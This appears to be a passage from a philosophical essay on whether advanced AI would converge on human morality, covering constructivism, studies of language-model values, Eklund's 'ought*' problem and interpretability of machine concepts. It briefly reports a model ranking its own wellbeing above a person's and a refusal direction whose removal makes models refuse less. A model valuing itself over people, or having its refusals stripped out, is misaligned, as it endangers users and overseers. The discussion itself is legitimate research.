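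Bostrom grants, for the sake of argument, that there are moral facts which move anyone who fully understands them. But he argues that a superb planner might still lack whatever faculty full understanding requires, or have other desires strong enough to outweigh the moral motive. Greater intelligence would therefore lead to the same morality only if it brought moral understanding with it and the resulting motive outweighed all others.

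*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites work that credits language models with consistently high moral understanding, which makes them less prone to exploit a badly worded instruction. This eases the old fear that a machine would cause a catastrophe by following its orders too literally. It has less bearing on a machine that understands perfectly well but has different goals.

### Coherent minds with alien values

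Constructivists about value deny that moral truths exist independently of all valuers. On the philosopher Sharon Street's version, an agent's reasons depend on what follows from its own values once it has the facts right and its values are consistent. Her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) examines what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, who make no mistakes of fact or logic but value very strange things.

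Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit called this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man need not be unintelligent, since he could plan his terrible Tuesdays with great skill. But he may not be very stable. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, discusses a reading on which his preferences change at midnight, so that he bitterly regrets the painful operation he booked for Tuesday. His earlier and later selves are then effectively in conflict, and a clever agent might change its preferences to end the conflict.

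An ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to torture people, is harder to dismiss. He knows exactly how much they suffer, and his plans are fully consistent. On Street's view, he has reason to go on torturing people, though everyone else has reason to stop him. A realist will answer that he has missed a moral truth. Perhaps he has, but the realist must then explain how more intelligence would help him find it, since he already knows all the ordinary facts and reasons flawlessly from them.

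If Street is right, a mind that becomes more intelligent moves towards a more consistent version of the values it started with. Mind children would start with values from human culture, so they could agree with humans about a great deal for a long time. This agreement would not be guaranteed, because conflicting inherited values, like circular preferences, can be made consistent in more than one way. Some constructivists are more hopeful and think certain norms bind every agent, or at least every social one. Such norms might give all social minds a few shared rules, but probably not a whole morality.

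### What happens to models' values as they grow

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values in 23 language models. They asked each model to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and modelled the chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* as

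P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ uses the normal curve to convert the gap between the two averages into a probability. With no gap, the model picks each option half the time. When the gap equals the square root in the formula, it picks the option with the higher average 84% of the time. A close fit means that one ranking explains most of the model's choices. The formula fitted larger models better, and circular preferences fell below 1% in the largest. The rankings of larger models were also more alike.

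The models' agreement looks like moral convergence, but Mazeika and colleagues think it probably comes from overlapping training data. Some of the values were also disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More reassuringly, larger models were strongly opposed to coercive power.

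Later work challenges the claim about coherence. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reasoned that a model which prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most worth choosing, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. A model passed a comparison only if it chose each better version at least as often as the worse ones. The average pass rate across 16 set-ups was 59.5%, although when models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

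Larger models did not reliably do better. With reasoning switched off, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 passed 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3% of comparisons. With reasoning on, they passed 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. The test is strict, because one small dip counts as failure, and the models' choices did mostly follow the quality of the outcome. The models did worst on religion and personal freedom, where Ajayi and colleagues suggest that they may be faithfully reproducing human disagreements. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, also found large inconsistencies in six models, but they studied judgements about what users want, not the models' own preferences.

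Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, reproduced the coherent rankings, which predicted 94.4% of choices not used to fit them. They then asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers instead urged the models to try hard, judges preferred the work done under stronger urging 76.8% of the time. The models produced worse work for plainly harmful causes, so values can affect what they do. But a consistent ranking on a questionnaire is poor evidence that a model will work harder for the outcomes it ranks highly.

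It is also unclear whether larger models move towards human morality. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave 75 model configurations dilemmas about whom a driverless car should hit, and measured how far their choices were from the human average. For each tenfold increase in model size, the distance was about 21% shorter. At that rate, a model would have to be roughly a thousand times as large to halve the distance. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) found the opposite trend when 21 models rated 116 kinds of misconduct. Larger models' ratings were generally further from those of a sample of Americans, mostly because they rated disloyalty and disobedience as less serious, and models from different developers disagreed systematically. Kirgis calls these results preliminary.

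The findings are compatible, since dilemmas about car crashes rarely involve loyalty, but neither measures progress towards moral truth. A model can move towards average opinion on one subject while moving away from it on another. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that a model's judgements may even depend on the language of the question.

Even clear agreement between today's models would be weak evidence about their distant descendants, because today's models learned from much the same human writing. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that sameness in models' output begins in the text-prediction stage of training, though its experiments concerned metaphors, not morals. Distant descendants may learn mainly from other machines or from their own experience, after many generations of selection and drift. The case for convergence would be much stronger if several minds that had never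 read human moral writing, and that had different needs and histories, came to deal honestly with parties too weak to harm them.

### Vinge's doubt about good and evil

Other writers in this debate assume separate minds that can agree or disagree. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, questioned that assumption in 1993. He thought the era after superhuman intelligence would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". He argued that this frame is based on the idea of isolated, unchanging minds with limited communication between them. Posthuman minds might copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand.

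Much of ordinary morality depends on people being separate. If one mind makes a promise to another and then merges with it, the promise is no longer owed to anyone. Theft makes little sense between minds that share everything, and it is hard to say which of two copies deserves the blame for what their original did. There may be no clear answer to whether such minds share human morality. Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, takes up Vinge's remark and adds that humans and posthumans may have no common standpoint from which to compare their lives. He concludes that people cannot evaluate posthumans before any exist.

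Vinge did not expect ethics to disappear. He suggested that future rules might distinguish self from others by how much information flows between them. He also mentioned the statistician I. J. Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", that people should treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them. Humans who stayed outside the merged minds would have good reason to hope for such a rule, because they would still be separate beings whom those minds could harm. Vinge admitted it was hard to say what the stronger party would gain by following it.

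## Moral argument when two communities mean different things by "ought"

Humans who stayed outside Vinge's merged minds might tell them, "You ought to spare people," and the minds might answer, in good English, "We ought not to." Both sides could be speaking the truth, even though they seem to disagree morally, if the minds' "ought" applied to different acts than the humans' "ought" does.

Philosophers have studied this possibility through imagined communities, not machines. The puzzle applies to any descendants whose "ought" has the same normative role as ours but a different reference. A word's normative role is its use in guiding action and criticism. People use "ought" to decide what to do, advise a friend or blame a stranger. A word's reference is what it applies to, which for "ought" is certain acts.

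### Moral Twin Earth

In the 1980s Richard Boyd and David Brink defended the view that moral properties are part of the natural world. On Boyd's account, moral words get their reference much as "water" does. People talked about water long before they knew chemistry, but their word referred to H₂O all along because H₂O caused and regulated their use of it. Hilary Putnam had imagined a Twin Earth where a different liquid, XYZ, fills the rivers. The people there also say "water", but their word refers to XYZ.

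Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons turned this comparison into an objection called Moral Twin Earth. Suppose that on Earth the use of "right" tracks good consequences, and that perfect reflection would lead everyone to a consequentialist theory. On Moral Twin Earth the use of "right" tracks certain duties, and perfect reflection would lead to a theory that forbids some acts even when they would do the most good. Both peoples use the word to guide their choices. If Boyd is right about reference, their words refer to different properties, so an Earthling who calls an act right does not contradict a twin who calls it wrong.

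Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, tell a similar story about Martians and find this result absurd, because humans and Martians who met would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. They call the theory chauvinistic because it builds one group's moral standards into the meaning of its words. They think the same problem may arise between two people on Earth. Putnam and his colleague Robert Nozick disagreed about whether a government may spend money on welfare, and further reflection seemed unlikely to settle the matter. If different standards regulated their use of moral words, Boyd's theory would imply that they were talking past each other.

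This objection relies on an intuition about a case described in little detail. David Merli replied that Horgan and Timmons never explain how the twins' words came to refer to different things, and that the intuition might weaken if they did. Elliott and Isserow argue that disagreement between communities poses no special problem for analytic naturalism, a related view that links moral words to natural properties through their meaning.

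### A community with a different "ought"

Matti Eklund, a philosopher at Uppsala University, found a version of the problem that doesn't depend on the intuition. In *Alternative Normative Concepts* (2012), he asks what would follow if the two communities' words did refer to different acts. In his scenario, Alternative, a community speaks a language much like English, and its words "good", "right" and "ought" have the same normative roles as ours but apply to different things. He means the "ought" that gives a final verdict after a person has weighed morality, self-interest and everything else, and he writes the other community's word as ought*. His 2017 book, *Choosing Normative Concepts*, develops the problem at length.

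Several theories of reference allow for Alternative. Boyd's does because two words can guide action in the same way and still have different causes. Frank Jackson's does because moral words, on his theory, refer to whatever best fits a community's most settled moral beliefs, and communities can settle on different beliefs. These theories are false if Alternative is impossible, but if it is possible, moral criticism between the communities becomes problematic.

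### An argument over a floodgate

Suppose Ruth, a human engineer, and Tarn, a descendant, share control of a floodgate above a village. The river is rising. Opening the gate would save the village but send the water over a farm and drown the farmer.

"You ought not to open it," says Ruth. "The village is empty." Tarn shows her a camera feed with five people on it, and she accepts that they are there. So far they have disagreed about a fact, and the evidence has settled it.

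"You still ought not to," she says. "The farmer has done nothing, and you would be killing him."

"I ought to," says Tarn. "One death is fewer than five."

Their different verdicts don't prove that they mean different things, because one of them could simply be wrong about what a shared word applies to. But suppose they compare many more cases, study the history of both languages and find that Alternative describes their situation. Ruth's "ought not" applies to killing an innocent person, while Tarn's "ought" applies to whatever leaves the fewest dead. Each had assumed that the other's word meant the same as their own, so this part of the quarrel was about meaning. They clear it up by writing Tarn's word as "ought*". Both now accept that Tarn ought not to open the gate and that Tarn ought* to open it.

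Ruth and Tarn no longer dispute any fact or definition. They disagree only about what to do, since Ruth wants the gate shut and Tarn wants it open.

Ruth tries once more. "You really ought to leave it shut, whatever you ought* to do."

"True," says Tarn. "And you really ought* to help me open it, whatever you ought to do."

She can add that it is wrong to be guided by ought*, and Tarn can answer that it is wrong* to be guided by "ought". Eklund describes a similar exchange with a community that is about to sacrifice an innocent child for the greater good. Its members answer every objection truthfully, but he writes that as the child dies we may still feel that "there is something there that ...". McPherson's review of *Choosing Normative Concepts* calls this an "alarming symmetry", because each side can match every criticism the other makes without error.

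### Why neither side can state the further question

Ruth may feel that a question remains about whose word to follow. But if she asks which word they ought to follow, she is using her own word, and the answer may trivially favour it. The same problem arises if Tarn asks which word they ought* to follow. Both questions have answers, but neither is the neutral question Ruth wanted to ask.

She could try to avoid both words by asking which of them marks a more fundamental division in nature. Eklund replies by comparing two communities that call different things "tasty". Suppose everything that one of them likes contains a particular chemical. Its word picks out a neater natural category, but that doesn't mean its members have better taste. Similarly, if physicists found that ought* marked a deeper division in nature than "ought", Ruth could reasonably ask what that had to do with drowning a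 farmer.

Stephanie Leary suggests that some properties may simply be normative, without further explanation. Eklund replies in *Reply to Critics* that the same difficulty returns. If "normative" guides action, it may have a rival, normative*. If it only describes, the suggestion no longer addresses the original question. McPherson is less convinced, and complains that Eklund's 2017 book dismisses the appeal to normative properties in a single paragraph.

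Someone who accepts Alternative can still insist that there is a further question that nobody can put into words, but Eklund finds this desperate. If there is no such question, he thinks it would be complacent to carry on as before and that people should attach less importance to what they ought to do, because they can claim nothing for "ought" that the other community can't claim for ought*.

His main target is the ardent realist, who believes that reality itself favours some ways of acting. A more modest realist says only that there are objective facts about what people ought to do. The problem doesn't refute that view, since there can also be objective facts about what they ought* to do. The problem is also much smaller if what people ought to do rarely differs from what they ought* to do, or differs only in trivial matters.

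### Whether the same role guarantees the same reference

The most direct reply is that Alternative is impossible because any two words with the same normative role must have the same reference, a principle Eklund calls referential normativity. If the principle is true, Ruth's and Tarn's words apply to the same acts, and at least one of them is wrong about the gate.

Ralph Wedgwood's theory would give this result. He starts with a word that means roughly "ought, all things considered, to prefer". If Ruth accepts that she ought in this sense to prefer a shut gate to an open one, she commits herself to having that preference. The word refers to whatever relation makes such preferences correct, and a preference is correct if it accords with the goal of practical reasoning. If such a word is possible, Ruth and Tarn could adopt it and use it to ask which of their old words to follow, so defenders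 need not show that the English "ought" works this way.

The shared role then gives Ruth's and Tarn's words the same reference only if practical reasoning has a goal and that goal is the same for both of them. Wedgwood treats the existence of such a goal as a substantive question.

Eklund adds that words might share a reference for a reason unrelated to how to act. He imagines a god who decides on a whim that every word with the role of "right" will refer to the same property. That would rule out Alternative, but it would give nobody a reason to pursue that property.

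He also worries about words whose roles differ slightly, a problem he calls the embarrassment of riches. Suppose Tarn's people use their "ought" to make decisions but never to blame anyone. Its role would no longer exactly match the role of Ruth's "ought", so referential normativity wouldn't guarantee that the two words share a reference, even though Ruth and Tarn would still be in conflict over the gate.

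Even if referential normativity is true, it means only that Ruth and Tarn are talking about the same thing. They might never agree about it, unless the believers in moral convergence are right.

### Expressivism and Golub's quasi-naturalism

Expressivists hold that moral claims express attitudes such as approval rather than simply describe the world. On this view Ruth and Tarn clearly disagree, because one disapproves of opening the gate and the other approves. Some philosophers have hoped that expressivism could also break the symmetry between their words.

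Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, considers what Allan Gibbard called the "last ought before action", the verdict a person reaches when all the facts are in. Perhaps every creature that thinks about what to do needs a concept with this role, but Eklund argues that these concepts need not all apply to the same acts.

Another expressivist argument relies on a minimal theory of truth, on which calling a sentence true expresses the same state of mind as the sentence itself. Suppose Ruth learns to use ought* to express approval, as Tarn does. She will call "Tarn ought* to open the gate" true only if she approves of opening it, and she would say that Tarn ought to open it under the same condition, so the two words seem to coincide. Eklund replies that this shows only that Ruth expresses the same attitude with both words. By the same method, Tarn would find that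 the words coincide and that both apply to opening the gate.

Camil Golub's more developed proposal, in *Quasi-naturalism and the Problem of Alternative Normative Concepts*, combines expressivism with the claim that moral properties are natural. In his view, words with the same normative role express the same concept, but this alone doesn't settle what they refer to. Two towns can use "rude" in the same way, to guide and criticise behaviour, although different acts count as rude in each.

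"Wrong" is different, according to Golub. Asking what the word refers to in either community is just asking which acts are wrong, and people answer that by moral argument. If Ruth can show that killing the farmer would be wrong, she has also shown that Tarn's word applies to it. Words with slightly different roles pose no great difficulty for Golub either. If another community's "ought" were closer to our "must", its members could still argue with us about how much to give to charity, because the two words would overlap enough in use.

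Tarn, however, can offer a moral case of its own. Golub admits that this leaves a challenge, but says it is the familiar problem of deep moral disagreement, which every realist faces. Eklund asks why Ruth's claims would be the true ones. If the answer lies in how the world is, or in the nature of the shared role, then philosophers who reject expressivism can give the same answer. Golub also explains "ought" in terms of acceptable standards of reasoning, and Eklund sees no reason why "acceptable" should lack a rival when "ought" has one. Golub's account gives Ruth and Tarn a subject to argue about, but their disagreement could remain unresolved however long they argue.

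### Whether Ruth can accept the rival word

Vermaire (2021), in *Against Schmought*, argues that Ruth should never have granted that Tarn's word applies to different acts. In his own example, a captured villain called Evil Genius agrees that he ought to stop trying to destroy the world, but adds that he "schmought" to continue. "Schmought" is the word that guides action among criminal masterminds.

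Vermaire holds that anyone who has the concept "ought" is committed to approving of an act if and only if the agent ought to do it. A word with the same role, such as "ought*", brings the same commitment. Suppose Ruth denies that Tarn ought to open the gate but grants that it ought* to. Her denial commits her to withholding approval, while her concession commits her to approving. Vermaire compares this to a man who goes through a list of acts, ticks every one he approves of, then circles every one he approves of, and leaves one ticked but not circled. To avoid the conflict, Ruth must hold that the two words apply to exactly the same acts, so that if Tarn ought not to open the gate, it ought* not to either.

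Eklund's reply in *Schmoughts for Naught?* (2023) relies on the difference between using a concept and reasoning about it. A historian can report which killings a medieval code counted as honourable without approving of any of them. If Ruth can report on Tarn's word in the same way, doing so does not commit her to approval. The historian's report makes it hard to accept Vermaire's view that saying what falls under a concept amounts to using it or endorsing its use.

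Tarn could also use Vermaire's argument. Tarn is sure that it ought* to open the gate, so it would conclude that it also ought to open it. Ruth and Tarn would each have to reject the other's account of the two words, and a bystander who trusted neither would not know whom to believe. Vermaire writes for people who already use "ought" and care about being rational, and he does not claim to persuade such a bystander. If someone asks whether his conclusion is also "schmational", he advises them to reject that word too.

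### When the only disagreement is about what to do

Justin Clarke-Doane, a philosopher at Columbia University, thinks the dispute would remain under any theory of meaning. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), he grants Timothy Williamson's claim that there are moral truths independent of our minds and that we know many of them. But on Clarke-Doane's view, Ruth could know everything about what she ought to do and what she ought* to do, and still have to decide which to go by.

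Clarke-Doane's argument would also limit what referential normativity can achieve. Suppose some law of language made every creature's "ought" refer to the same property. Ruth could still ask whether to go by a different property, one that favours opening the gate. As Clarke-Doane puts it, even an "omniscient semanticist" could not resolve the practical dilemma by finding out what our words refer to.

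One reply is that knowing what you ought to do is the same as settling what to do, so there is no gap between them. Clarke-Doane asks what "settling" means. If it describes a factual relation between knowledge and action, there will be a rival relation, settling*, and Ruth must choose between them. If it expresses a commitment, the choices end, but they end because of that commitment rather than further knowledge. Ruth and Tarn can accept any number of truths about "ought" and ought* together, but they can't open the gate and also leave it shut.

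Eklund also considers the idea that the further question calls for a decision and has no factual answer. This would explain why something seems to remain after Ruth and Tarn have agreed on every truth, without requiring reality to favour either side. He is cautious about the idea because "what to do" may be another way of saying "what one ought to do", or may have a rival of its own.

Clarke-Doane suggests that people may not need moral knowledge to make such decisions. To decide to help a drowning child, someone has to know that the child is drowning and that they can help, but not that helping would be good. If that is right, Ruth's objection to opening the gate doesn't depend on her word having a special status. She objects because the farmer would drown, which is true whatever Tarn calls it. Eklund's argument may make "ought" less important without giving her any reason to care less about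 the farmer.

She can also reason with Tarn in its own terms. If she discovers that the diverted water would poison a well and kill ten people downstream, Tarn ought* to leave the gate shut, and she can show it the evidence. Without such a fact, they would have to bargain or find some other way to decide who controls the gate.

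## How a machine's concepts can differ from human ones

Ruth and Tarn could argue about the floodgate because they both saw a river, a village and a farmer. A mind child might sort the same scene into kinds of thing that Ruth has no words for, so she couldn't be sure what it was proposing to do. (The philosopher Donald Davidson denied that the idea of rival conceptual schemes makes sense, which is a separate argument.) Researchers can look for such differences directly in today's neural networks, because they can read every number inside a network.

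### Finding a distinction inside a network

The numbers inside a neural network are much easier to read than to interpret. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a woman named Lucie whose bank denies her a mortgage because a neural network gave her a low credit score. The bank shows her the whole calculation. She points to one neuron, a small unit in the middle of the network, whose output begins with 13,483, and asks what that number indicates about her. The bank can tell her where the number came from and where it goes next, but insists that it means nothing by itself.

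The bank may be right about that neuron, because networks often store a distinction as a pattern across many units. At each layer, or stage of the calculation, the network's state is a list of numbers called activations. The list marks a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and a distinction can correspond to a direction in that space. If a layer has only two units and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), we can measure how far a state lies along it by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The state (3, 4) scores 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, while (4, −3) scores 0. The first unit is more active in the second state, so someone who watched only that unit would wrongly think the second state scored higher.

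To find a direction, researchers record the network's activations for many examples that have some property and many that lack it, then fit a direction that separates the two groups. They call this detector a probe. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the information, so researchers also push the activations along the direction, or remove the part that lies along it, and see whether the output changes.

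*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how models represent concepts. One team found a direction in models' internal activations associated with refusing requests. Removing it made models refuse much less often, and adding it made them refuse more. Models can also arrange concepts in other shapes, such as a circle for the days of the week, which they use for arithmetic with dates.

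### Distinctions with no human counterpart

Pierucci and colleagues ask whether models use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept, unlike refusal and weekdays, which were human concepts before anyone looked for them in a network. They call the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses model-native, and write the full set as *M*. *H* is the part of *M* that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The rest, *X* = *M* \ *H*, are xeno-representations. These don't include unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas. For example, anyone who knows what a woman and a fish are can understand the idea of a mermaid without having seen one.

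They support the possibility with an argument about cardinality, the size of sets. Any property of a network's internal state, such as "the refusal direction is strong", picks out a set of possible states, and every set of states defines a property. A description is a finite string of symbols, so a numbered list can include every possible description. If there are infinitely many possible states, no such list covers every property. Given an endless sequence of different states, a new property can be defined so that the first state has it exactly when the first description does not apply to that state, the second has it exactly when the second description does not apply, and so on. The new property differs from every described property in at least one state, so no description on the list fits it.

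Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states. Someone could in principle describe any property by listing whether each state has it, but the list may be too long to write out. Ten units that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Each state either has a given property or lacks it, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible properties, a number with 309 digits. Most of them have no short description. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ strings have under 1,014 binary digits, so fewer than one property in a thousand can have a description that short. This is hardly a problem for ten units, since a list of 1,024 entries fits on a page. With 300 units, the list would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

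The number of properties that can be defined over a system's states does not show that the system uses distinctions beyond human understanding. A panel of ten light switches has 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ such properties, and nobody thinks it has alien concepts. The same count applies to ten brain cells that either fire or stay silent, so if the count were enough, every human brain would use distinctions beyond human understanding. Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary collections of states that play no part in what the system does. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that only experiments can show whether a trained model uses any distinction that people cannot grasp. They also expect a model's concepts to overlap heavily with human ones, because models learn mostly from what people have written.

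Pierucci and colleagues more usefully separate locating a representation from saying what it means. A team might find the same pattern of activity across thousands of inputs, strengthen or weaken it, and predict the effect on the output each time, yet have no idea what it represents. Lucie's bank could do the same with the number 13,483. Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for patterns that researchers can find repeatedly and that affect the model's behaviour, but for which every attempted description is poor or unstable.

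They haven't yet found a xeno-representation. All their examples are hypothetical, such as a meaningful halfway point between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. They reply that researchers have mostly looked for concepts they could already name, so naturally they found familiar ones. That is a fair point about the search, but it gives no reason to think there is anything else to find. The proposed test also has a weakness. A description may fail simply because nobody has thought of the right one, so a distinction that looks alien for years could turn out to be easy for people to learn.

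### How far machines agree with one another

If separately built networks arrive at the same distinctions, perhaps the structure of the world leads every good learner to them, including humans. Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

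*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) explains the measure at the centre of their account, which compares how often two events occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log( *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) )

Suppose lightning and thunder each occur in 1% of the minutes in a stormy month and occur together in 0.8%. If they were unrelated, they would coincide in only 0.01% of minutes, so they occur together 80 times as often as chance predicts, a ratio whose natural logarithm is about 4.4. A system trained on video and one trained on weather diaries would both have reason to represent the two events as closely related. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* nevertheless rejects the Platonic version, arguing that the probabilities of events are not themselves a representation, so representations can't converge on them.

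Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the comparison with 1,024 pairs of images and texts and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. They found two problems with the measurements that can make larger models seem more alike than they are. Some measures of similarity rise with the number of units in a layer, even between unrelated networks. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models are more likely to produce a close match by chance.

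To correct for both, they shuffled the texts so that they no longer matched the images, repeated the whole comparison many times, and recorded the score τ that the shuffled data rarely exceeded. They then rescaled the real score *s*, which has a maximum of 1, to (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), and set anything below τ to zero. If the real score is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, the corrected score is 0.2.

After this correction, most of the evidence for overall convergence disappeared. On one standard measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Agreement about close neighbours held up much better. For each item, Gröger and colleagues listed the ten nearest items in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. By chance, the lists would share about 1% of their entries. The correlation between this overlap and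 the language model's ability stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with vision models about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart the items were.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that this weaker agreement does not justify conclusions about a single underlying reality. It is also an agreement among machines. Two electronic noses from different manufacturers might sort coffee samples into the same groups because the chemical differences are real, although no human taster could smell them. Their agreement would be good evidence that they had detected something. It would give the taster no help in understanding it. (Work on natural latents tries to establish when different minds must find the same summaries of the world useful.)

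### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess allows a more direct comparison with people, because players have been naming its concepts for centuries. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still recover many human chess concepts from its activations. Playing the game seems to have led the program to some of the ideas that people found useful.

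In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues tested a different chess network for six human concepts, including control of the centre and knights on secure advanced squares. Their detectors were right up to about 85% of the time in the network's early layers, but typically only 50% to 65% of the time by layer 15 of 18. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers conclude that the later layers process positions in an increasingly alien way. But the decline doesn't show that new concepts replaced the human ones, because the later layers might only have dropped information that the network no longer needed to choose a move.

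Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the new concepts themselves. AlphaZero chooses moves by exploring a tree of possible continuations. The researchers took the line of play it preferred and compared it with lines it had rejected. They searched for a direction *v* that scored the preferred line at least as high at every step:

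*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻

Here *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations at step *t* of the preferred and rejected lines. Many directions may satisfy the inequality, so the team chose the one whose entries had the smallest total absolute value, which tends to make most of them zero. For plans that work by preventing something, the team reversed the inequality.

The researchers then discarded most candidate concepts that were unlikely to be worth teaching. A concept had to help an AI agent that lacked it play similar positions better, and it had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. In one example, most players would capture with a rook and press the attack on an exposed king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to begin regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. This is slow and relieves the pressure on the king, but it is the only plan that keeps White's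 advantage. The researchers roughly describe the concept as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and admit that any such label oversimplifies it.

Four grandmasters, all winners of world titles, took part in the teaching experiment that Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) describe in their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They first solved puzzles alone, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried further puzzles based on the same concepts. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in all. The share of answers matching AlphaZero's rose from 0% to 42% for one player, 33% to 58% for another, 25% to 42% for a third and 38% to 44% for the fourth.

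All four players improved, but the samples were very small. The percentages are consistent with 12 or 16 puzzles in each phase, so the smallest gain amounts to one more correct answer. The study compared the players' later scores only with their own earlier ones, and practice could account for part of the difference. Their comments suggest that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans.

The experiment is the best evidence so far that people can learn a machine's concept when nobody knew in advance what it was. It provides little evidence about how many machine concepts people could learn, because the researchers selected concepts for teachability and taught them to some of the world's strongest players. The concepts also may not have been very alien, since Schut and colleagues report that they often combined known chess ideas, though in ways that break traditional principles. By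 the definitions in *Xeno-Interpretability*, a concept that a grandmaster has learned belongs to *H*, even if it was in *X* before. The boundary between *H* and *X* therefore depends partly on how much effort people put into learning.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters could learn a concept from positions on a board without an exact definition, but in most subjects people would need a word for it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that researchers should coin new words. If a network has a unit that responds to cheerful reviews, calling it the "sentiment" unit encourages people to assume that it matches the human idea, while a new word would remind them that it may not.

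They expect machines' concepts to diverge from human ones once machines surpass people, because the machines will then know how to do things that people don't. Others object that machines will come to share human concepts as they grow, or that a long enough description in ordinary English could always express a machine's concept. They reply to the second objection that such descriptions are too clumsy to think with. Someone who had to say "a building for people to live in" every time they meant "house" would struggle to come up with "houseboat".

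One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it. Everything else stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word. Researchers used this method to teach Gemma, a Google model, a word for variety, and asked it to guess a number from one to nine. Without the word, Gemma kept guessing five or seven and had about a 20% chance of finding the right number in a hundred guesses, while random guessing would have a 69% chance in ten. With the new word in the prompt, the guesses became far more varied.

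That word gave the machine a human concept. To learn about one of the machine's own concepts, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma to score its own answers and trained a word for whatever distinguished the ones it scored highest. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was extremely good in this sense, but refused when asked for one that was extremely *not* good, saying that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. Refusals were often the answers it scored lowest. The difference was modest, with average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, but the researchers had learned something about Gemma's standards from the word.

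In a later study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma what its new words meant. It offered "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. This seemed wrong, but asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms.

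A stronger model also turned Gemma's answers to a dozen questions into a fuller description of each new word. Across seven concepts, these descriptions produced an average of 83% of the intended change in behaviour, compared with 92% for the new words themselves and 39% for the best one-word synonyms.

The machines' use of "lack" to mean brevity is an odd choice of word for an ordinary concept, and a one-line glossary would explain it. The researchers had also chosen nearly all the concepts in advance, so the experiments show that people and models can agree on a name for something people already understand. Finding words for distinctions that nobody chose is harder. Tools that translate a network's internal activity into text are one attempt to do this.

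### When a goal outlives its concepts

A change in concepts can also alter what an agent values. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains, and its goal may refer to things in that model. If the agent adopts a more accurate model without those things, the goal is undefined until the agent translates it into the new model's terms. De Blanc's example is an agent that wants to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and has to work out what it now wants.

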